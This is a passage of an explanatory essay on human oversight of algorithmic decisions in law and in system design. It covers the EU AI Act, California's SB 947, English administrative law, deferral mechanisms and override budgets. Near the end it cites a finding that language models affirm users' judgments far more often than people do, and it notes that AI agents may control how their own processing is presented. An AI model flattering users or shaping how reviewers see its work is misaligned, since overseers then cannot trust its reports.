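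Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission and the practical power to act within the time available. The ICO's criteria specify when a review must happen but not how long it should take, and none of the data protection laws sets a minimum time. A caseworker with 200 recommendations to review in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the agency must either use five caseworkers instead of one or accept that most of its reviews are a formality.

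Formal authority to override an algorithm may also have little effect in practice. An official whose manager questions every override but never an approval has a strong reason to approve.

Guidance from the EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, is stricter than most legal definitions, which concern what reviewers are able to do. It defines oversight as meaningful only if it actively improves the quality of decisions. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm would meet most legal definitions because they had information, discretion and unquestioned authority, but on average they would fail the EDPS test.

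The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also warns that people often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them. It calls for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. These are recommendations to the government, so the existing rules still apply.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used for recruitment, credit and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For some uses of remote biometric identification,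 such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border work.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and vehicles.

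Baum and Laux think Articles 14 and 22 require different kinds of human involvement. Article 22 is widely read as requiring what they call a gate, a person who must sign every decision, while Article 14 requires a switch, a person who must be ready and able to step in. A clerk who reads and signs every refusal may satisfy Article 22 but miss a fault that affects one group of applicants, because the fault is visible only across hundreds of files. Organisations may give both roles to the same person, but Baum and Laux warn that they then need to design the work to accommodate both.

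Article 14 also requires the overseer to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This gives some guidance on when to intervene. For example, an overseer has a clear reason to stop a system that treats foreign nationality as a sign of fraud. It gives less guidance when a result is merely harsh, or when the overseer must choose between two benefits that are not rights.

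### Corroboration in California

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers from 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, they must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

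The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. Employees can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The reviewer may check the output against personnel files, witness interviews or a manager's evaluations, but may also use the data that went into the output. If a warehouse system reports that a packer arrived late six times, a manager could confirm this from the same clock records. That would catch a misreading of the records, but not a faulty clock. The final law omits the "independent investigation" required by an earlier version, which the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes.

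Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the successive versions, shows that they removed workers' right to sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law instead, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators also changed "worker" to "employee" in many places and dropped "deactivation" from the main duties, so drivers like Uber's may not benefit if the law treats them as contractors. However, once a case shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the output. This helps employees, who rarely have access to the evidence.

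The law requires the reviewer to reject an output only for reasons that concern its accuracy or completeness. Suppose the packer was late because her husband was dying. A sympathetic manager could call the output incomplete because it leaves out the reason. But if the system had recorded the reason and still recommended dismissal, the manager could corroborate every fact. The law would then allow the employer to dismiss her or keep her, and it has no rule for choosing between the two.

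### Does an official have to question the advice?

Public authorities in England have an older duty to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty may apply when an official takes advice from a machine. Lord Diplock described it in a 1976 case in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to follow an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, and he lost.

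*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) argues that this duty binds officials who rely on AI. (Samiul Huq is not the Aziz Huq who argued for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) If a recommendation materially influences an official, the official should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far to look depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. For example, a housing officer who follows a score might need to know whether anyone has tested the system on applicants like those in the borough. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key data came from.

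Lord Diplock's other question, whether the decision-maker asked the right question, may be just as useful. A score for the risk that a claim is inaccurate does not establish whether a family should lose its whole allowance. An official who relies on the score alone to decide that has arguably asked the wrong question, however reliable the score is.

In enforcing this duty, courts generally let the authority decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Samiul Huq discusses, doubts this is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. *The Tameside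 Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent ruling that suggests a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants, which gives Craig's view some support.

The duty requires an official to be properly informed. But an official who has thoroughly investigated the system and found it accurate may still have no guidance on whether to accept a cruel result.

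### When should the reviewer overrule?

The table compares what the rules say about this.

| Rule | When a person must be available | Stated ground for overruling |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, or on request under the contract and consent exceptions | None |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | On request, for a solely automated significant decision | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
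| California's SB 947 | Before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone mainly because of an output | Nobody can corroborate the output, or it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading |
| Rule against fettering discretion | Whenever a statute leaves the authority a choice | Something about the case justifies an exception to the policy |
| Hardship clause | Whenever the clause applies | The result is too harsh or unfair in this case |

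Data protection law covers bank loans, school places and parking fines, and no single list of grounds would suit them all, which is a decent reason for the gaps in the first two rows. Still, a reviewer who never overrules the algorithm and one who overrules it against people he dislikes can both meet the ICO's criteria. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may apply to the second reviewer, but the first may be hard to fault if he reads every file.

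The *rule against fettering discretion* in English administrative law comes closer to an answer. If Parliament gives an authority a choice, the authority may adopt a policy for making it, but must remain willing to consider exceptions. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1970, the Board of Trade had refused investment grants for items costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The Lords upheld the refusal because an authority that handles many applications may have a firm policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

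A cutoff in a computer program is much like the Board's £25 limit. Suppose a council may house anyone it considers to be in need, and its software rejects applicants who score below 60. A woman with 58 points writes that her former partner has found out where she lives, which the application form did not cover. If an official replies that the score is final, the official has unlawfully fettered the council's discretion. If the official considers her letter and still refuses, the decision may be lawful, because the rule requires officials to keep an open mind but lets them decide how much weight to give her reason.

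The rule does not apply where the statute leaves officials no choice. As long as the Dutch courts held that the benefits law required full repayment, officials had no discretion to fetter. Similarly, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. This keeps a person involved in decisions where the law requires judgment, but it does not help someone whom a clear rule treats unjustly.

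Hardship clauses are meant for that person. Section 227 of Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax offices waive all or part of a debt if collecting it would be inequitable in the individual case. Officials applying such a clause, like the one the Dutch added to their benefits law, know what to look for, and a court can review their refusal to look. The clause doesn't define how much hardship is too much, so two offices may treat similar families differently until courts or ministers develop a practice.

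Britain could bring the two kinds of rule together without a new act of Parliament. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to add requirements to the safeguards for automated decisions. They could probably require the person who intervenes to consider whether the result is out of proportion to what the applicant did. As the law stands, though, that protection would cover only decisions made solely by automated means, so it would not help an applicant whose refusal an official had already read and signed.

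## How can a system be built so that people can stop an intolerable output?

Most of these laws put a person into the process but do little to help that person notice or stop a cruel result. How an agency builds its system matters at least as much. A benefits office might use software to recover childcare allowance under the strict Dutch rule. One family on its list has proved €11,520 of its €12,000 in costs and now owes €9,000. The office has several chances to stop that demand, some before the software runs and some long after the letter goes out, but none of them would catch every such case.

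### Limits that no weight can outbid

People can decide in advance which actions the software may take. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) calls this anticipatory oversight, a term it takes from Baum and Laux.

Unlike a heavy penalty, a limit cannot be outweighed by other scores. Suppose the software gives each possible demand a score for deterrence, multiplies it by a weight *w*, and subtracts a score for hardship. The full demand scores 50 for deterrence and 200 for hardship, and a proportionate demand scores 10 and 5. When *w* is 1, the proportionate demand scores higher, by 5 to −150. If a fraud scandal leads a minister to raise *w* to 10, the full demand scores higher, by 300 to 95, although nobody has reconsidered what it does to the family. A rule that the software may not leave a household with less than the legal minimum to live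 on would remove the full demand before the comparison starts, whatever the value of *w*.

Designers can set limits only on harms that they foresee and can measure. For example, the office may have only last year's income figures and so miss a father who lost his job in March. Limits can also conflict. If a second limit forbids the office to write off any debt, some families will have no permitted outcome, and the software should then pass the case to an official instead of quietly relaxing one of the limits. The office also has to control who can edit the limits, because a limit that a programmer can raise at will works like any other adjustable weight.

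### Estimates and options in place of a verdict

When several outcomes remain, the software can display them without recommending one. For this family, the screen could show the full demand, a repayment of €360 and a waiver, with the estimated effect of each on the household and the treasury. The official would then have to choose. The Kentucky evidence suggests that leaving out a recommendation matters, since adding one to the ratings there changed judges' decisions.

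An estimate also lets people correct for a known fault. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) describes a widely used formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. The usual cutoff for prescribing statins is 7.5 percent, but the formula overestimates the risk for East Asian patients, so clinicians often use a different cutoff for them. This would be hard to do if the software showed only a recommendation to prescribe.

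Estimates can still mislead the people who read them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. An office can reduce this effect by asking officials for a provisional view before showing them the estimate, though that takes longer. Officials also need the original documents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build AI agents that control how their own processing is presented, and that reviewers must be able to check independently. In the benefits office, that means reading the mother's letter as well as the software's summary of it.

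Officials can easily overlook an option that isn't on the screen. If the designers list full, partial and no repayment, a busy official may not think of suspending the debt until the father finds work. A menu of options for each of 10,000 families is also a lot to read, so most offices will let the software settle most cases and send the rest to a person.

### Which cases should go to a person?

In the simplest design, the software gives each answer a confidence score and refers the case to an official when the score falls below a cutoff. The share of cases it does not refer is its *coverage*. At 90 percent coverage, an office with 10,000 cases would send its officials the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

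A more refined method, *learning to defer*, also estimates how well the person would do. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this method to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who treated the prediction and the decision to refer as a single problem. Suppose the software is right in 70 percent of cases of one type and officials are right in 65 percent. The software should keep those cases despite its low confidence, because referring them would add mistakes. If it is right in 90 percent of cases of another type and officials are right in 97 percent, it should refer them even though it is fairly confident.

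This is a good way to divide up predictions, but it would not help the family with the €9,000 debt. Low confidence indicates that the answer is in doubt, and the strict rule leaves no doubt about this family's case. If the office trained its software on past decisions, the records would show thousands of similar families repaying everything, and the software would predict the same again with near certainty. Better training would only make it more confident. Learning to defer could not establish that officials would handle the case better, either. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes training examples with known correct answers and a record of what the experts said, but there is no agreed answer to train on when people disagree about whether a result is tolerable.

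An office therefore needs reasons besides low model confidence for referring a case to a person. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also refers predictions that look unfair, even when the model's confidence is high. The system first checks whether the person belongs to a subgroup that the model tends to treat worse than comparable people. If so, it finds the ten most similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it, and compares how many in each set had the good outcome. If the gap is more than 30 percentage points, the system marks the prediction as unfair.

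The researchers tested this on income data, with the software deciding roughly 80 percent of cases. Referral by uncertainty alone raised one model's accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. But among people with high incomes, the rates at which the model wrongly labelled Black women and white men as low earners differed by 40 percentage points, a wider gap than with no referral. With the fairness trigger, accuracy was 80 percent and the largest such gap between groups fell to 20 points. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) similarly found that declining to answer uncertain cases reduces errors but does not balance predictions between groups.

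The system also gives the reviewer its reasons. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women in their thirties, both managers, whom the model confidently labelled as low earners although most of the similar white men earned a lot. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, so a reviewer could overrule it. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers would reason this way. Their system also reverses some predictions without human review when they look both unfair and uncertain. A benefits office should not allow this if the reversal could hurt the claimant.

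A comparison with similar people still misses harsh treatment that everybody receives. If the office demands €9,000 from every family in this position, the software will find no family that was treated better. The simplest remedy is to refer cases to a person when the consequence is large, for instance when a demand exceeds a month's income or is more than five times the sum in doubt. The family's demand is nearly 19 times the €480 it could not prove. Disagreement between optimisers with different weights, as in Wang's ensemble, could also trigger a referral, which would serve Chang's aim of handing hard choices to people. If 400 of the 10,000 demands were referred and each took half an hour to review, one official could review them all in about six weeks.

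Any trigger for human review changes the mix of cases that reviewers see, which can affect their judgment. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants recognised 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62 percent when nine in ten were. They seem to have distrusted long runs of the same answer and switched to the wrong one, although the researchers call this evidence exploratory. Deciding benefits is very different from sorting galaxies online, but an official whose referred cases nearly all deserve relief might also start refusing some because so many approvals in a row feel wrong. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their cases may be a skewed selection, which takes almost no effort.

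Referral can also waste information the software has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses an artificial task in which the right answer depends on two facts, one available to the machine and the other to the expert. Even a perfect choice between their answers does worse than an answer based on both facts. The official who takes over the family's case should therefore have the letter and, ideally after forming her own first impression, the payment analysis.

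### Overriding with a reason on file

The official then needs the power to change the result, and the office needs a record of why she changed it. On a short form, she can state whether she is relying on a missing fact, the purpose of the rule or the result being unacceptable, and what evidence she has.

The form can discourage overrides. If an approval takes one click and an override takes ten minutes of typing, an official with 40 files to clear that day has a reason to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing agreements with the system as well as disagreements. An office could require a one-sentence explanation for either decision, or pick one approval in twenty at random and ask the official to justify it.

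Recording reasons does not help families whose files never reach an official. The recorded reasons may also be untrue, since someone who decided for a bad reason can write down a good one.

### A budget for overrides

Officials can rarely override as often as they would like. In the model of housing for homeless people by Pokharel and colleagues, discussed earlier, a caseworker can make at most *K* overrides over *T* cases. In each case, two households want one place, and an override moves it from the more vulnerable household to the other. The gain from overriding, Δ, is how much more the second household would benefit than the first, or zero if it would not benefit more. If the two benefits are independent draws from the same distribution, half of all cases offer a gain.

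Let *W*(*τ*, *k*) be the total gain that a caseworker can expect from holding *k* overrides with *τ* cases left, including the present one. A caseworker who overrides now faces the remaining *τ* − 1 cases with *k* − 1 overrides instead of *k*. It is therefore worth overriding when

Δ ≥ *W*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override. If the caseworker has only one override, the last term is zero, because having no overrides has no value.

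The earlier example has one override, a one-half chance that each case offers a gain, and gains that average 10. If the gains also follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare, a share e^(−*t*/10) of them exceeds any threshold *t*. The gains above the threshold exceed it by 10 on average.

With one case left, the caseworker should use the override on any gain. As before, that makes it worth 5, which is the threshold with two cases left. About 61 percent of gains exceed 5, and the caseworker who sees one collects the excess on top of the 5 that the override was already worth. With two cases left, the override is therefore worth

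5 + ½ × e^(−0.5) × 10 ≈ 8.03,

which is the threshold with three cases left. The same step gives the threshold with four.

| Cases left | Threshold | Chance of using the override on this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 18% |

A gain of 7 justifies using a single override when two cases are left, but not when three are. With two overrides and three cases left, the threshold is only about 2, because keeping both overrides for the last two cases is worth 10 and keeping one is worth 8.03.

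Pokharel and colleagues prove that rescaling the gains leaves these percentages unchanged. If the office measures gains in days of stable housing instead of weeks, every gain becomes seven times as large. The value of keeping an override is an average of such gains, so it also becomes seven times as large, and the same cases clear the threshold. The same cases would also clear it if the stakes really were seven times higher, so an agency cannot tell from its override rate how much good the overrides do.

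The shape of the distribution affects behaviour. Saving the override for a later case is worthwhile when a few cases offer enormous gains and most offer little. In one family of distributions with the same average benefit per household, widening the spread of benefits reduced the chance of using the override on the first of two cases from 32 to 20 percent.

### The St. Louis records

To see whether caseworkers behave this way, Pokharel and colleagues examined records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers could place a household in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because caseworkers had no official formula at the time, the researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to infer the usual practice. About 21 percent of placements departed from it, and the researchers counted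 these as overrides.

When transitional housing had 4.4 more departures than usual in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would override the tree's prediction of transitional housing and send a household to a shelter were 19 percent lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10 percent higher, but that estimate was only marginally significant. The odds of any override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

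The researchers describe this as a check that the data are consistent with the model, which falls well short of confirming it. They could not observe the gains, and the use of discretion would probably vary with scarcity even if nobody was saving overrides for later. Using overrides early fits the model when gains are fairly uniform, but Mondays might also bring more unusual cases because some households wait until after the weekend. Some of the apparent overrides may be the tree's mistakes. The researchers argue that such mistakes would weaken the associations and could not create them if the mix of cases stays stable, an assumption they cannot test.

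### When the budget runs out

The model puts every gain on one scale. A caseworker may have to compare another year of stable housing for one family with a teenager's escape from a violent relative, and must express both as numbers before applying the threshold. If some values are incommensurable, there may be no correct numbers. The model also counts an override as a gain whenever the less vulnerable household would benefit more. It gives no priority to the worst-off, so a follower of Rawls would reject many of these gains.

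A fixed budget has a more practical fault. In the example with three cases, a caseworker who follows the best possible policy has a 46 percent chance of having used the override before the last case arrives. The caseworker then cannot override that case, even if doing so would bring a gain of 100. An office that allows 50 overrides a year might use the last one in October, and an official who finds the €9,000 demand in December would have to let it through. Topping up the budget every month would shorten the periods without overrides but would not prevent them.

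Intolerable cases should therefore not count against the budget. This exemption invites abuse. With three cases left, a caseworker gives up about 8 in expected future gains by using an ordinary override and nothing by using an exempt one. Anyone with a case worth 7 therefore has a reason to call it intolerable, and if everyone does so, the budget no longer limits overrides. The office could require a second official to review each exempt override within a few days. An override that only delays a debt should take effect at once, since the office can still collect later if the reviewer disagrees. If the reviewer finds that the override was a sensible but ordinary use of discretion, the office can count it against the budget and impose no further penalty. A penalty would teach officials not to claim the exemption in doubtful cases, some of which will be intolerable.

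The office should also publish how many exemptions officials claim. If the number doubles while the caseload stays level, either officials are applying the category more loosely or the rule has become harsher, and the reasons on file should help show which. Because housing places are limited, even a fully justified override takes a place from another household, and the second official should consider that household too.

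### Time, training and freedom to disagree

An official may have all these powers and still approve everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the result, enough knowledge to see when to change it, control over one's own actions, which fatigue can undermine, and the motivation to do the job well. In their workshops, people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades. Like referral by uncertainty, however, that approach can miss a grade that is badly unfair but not borderline.

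Reviewers need training as well as enough time for each file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. The training should also include correctly computed results that the office would want someone to stop, like the €9,000 demand. To measure how well the review works, the office could later add similar invented files to the normal queue. If officials stop 12 of 20, the review probably catches about 60 percent of such cases.

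The same work says that overriding a result should not harm an official's career where managers measure throughput. An official who stops to question a result closes fewer files, so a daily target penalises her even if no manager intends it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that developers judge AI agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Office staff judged in the same way will probably approve results quickly.

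Officials also need colleagues to argue with. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks that confident-looking AI output may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 percent more often than people did. An official who asks a chatbot about a doubtful refusal is therefore more likely to be told she is right than one who asks a colleague. A weekly meeting about difficult cases might help more than another on-screen explanation.

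Freedom to disagree also makes it easier for officials to act on prejudice. Suppose they waive the debts of 30 percent of 200 Dutch families and 18 percent of 200 other families with similar debts and similar proof. The standard error of that 12-point gap is about 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The office could also apply the test by Lenders and colleagues to its own staff's decisions, comparing each refused family with the ten most similar Dutch families and the ten most similar families of other nationalities. If relief depends on nationality, the office should reopen the refusals and require a second opinion on future ones. Banks adds that professional users reviewing AI output on their own have repeatedly failed to prevent bias, so the office also has to work on the system's design.

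### Appeal by the person affected

The family may know things that the official doesn't and that the software has no data on. An appeal gives them a chance to stop a result that everyone else let through.

Researchers who work on *recourse* study what a person would have to change to get a different decision. The mother might learn that she needs her childminder's signature on the contract, which helps if the childminder can still be found. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that recourse usually begins after somebody has fixed the target, such as credit or eligibility. A mother who thinks the repayment is out of all proportion wants someone to reconsider the demand, not advise her on satisfying the rule, and an appeal should allow that. Someone other than the original official should hear the appeal, with the power to grant relief because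 the result is unacceptable and without having to use up a limited override. The office should also stop collecting the money in the meantime, because a family that wins after two years may already have lost its home.

Appeals, like hardship clauses, mostly help people who know to ask for them. When an appeal succeeds for a reason that also applies to other families, the office should reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask. Some people cannot appeal because they never learn that the software passed them over for help. Others are harmed by a decision about somebody else, like the neighbour of a defendant whom a judge wrongly releases.

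### Using overrides to change the rule

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study many results and then redesign the system or the work around it. They also describe a compliance layer, which enforces laws and contracts. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An official who grants the same exception every week but cannot get anyone to reconsider the rule is in a similar position.

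Suppose officials waive the debt in 180 of 200 cases in which a contract lacked only a signature. The other 20 families may have had stricter officials, and families whom the software never referred to an official got no waiver. The office could commit in advance to reconsidering a rule once officials have granted the same exception in, for example, more than half of at least 50 cases. Whoever has authority over the rule would then have to change it or publish a reason for keeping it. If the rule changes, the software could grant the waiver to everyone who qualifies.

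A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the rule has improved or that officials have stopped checking its outputs. The invented files in the queue can help to show which has happened. Officials' behaviour can also shift while the rule stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a finding by Stevenson that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

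If the software were retrained automatically on the overrides, without the committee, it would learn the officials' prejudices along with their good judgment and apply both to every family. The lecturer in the study by Faas and colleagues was cautious about retraining on human feedback. Over three months, eight tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The team updated the model with this feedback only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before students used an assistant that it had changed.

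This caution led the tutors to doubt that their work made any difference. The researchers added a filter for choosing conversations, which made the task more stimulating, and a way to share comments, which gave the tutors a sense of community, but neither removed the doubt. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface will not resolve this doubt when overseers cannot see their interventions change the system or reach the people affected. Eight tutors at one university are weak evidence, but caseworkers could easily lose heart for the same reason. An office could tell them each month which of their exceptions had changed the rule and why it had rejected the others.
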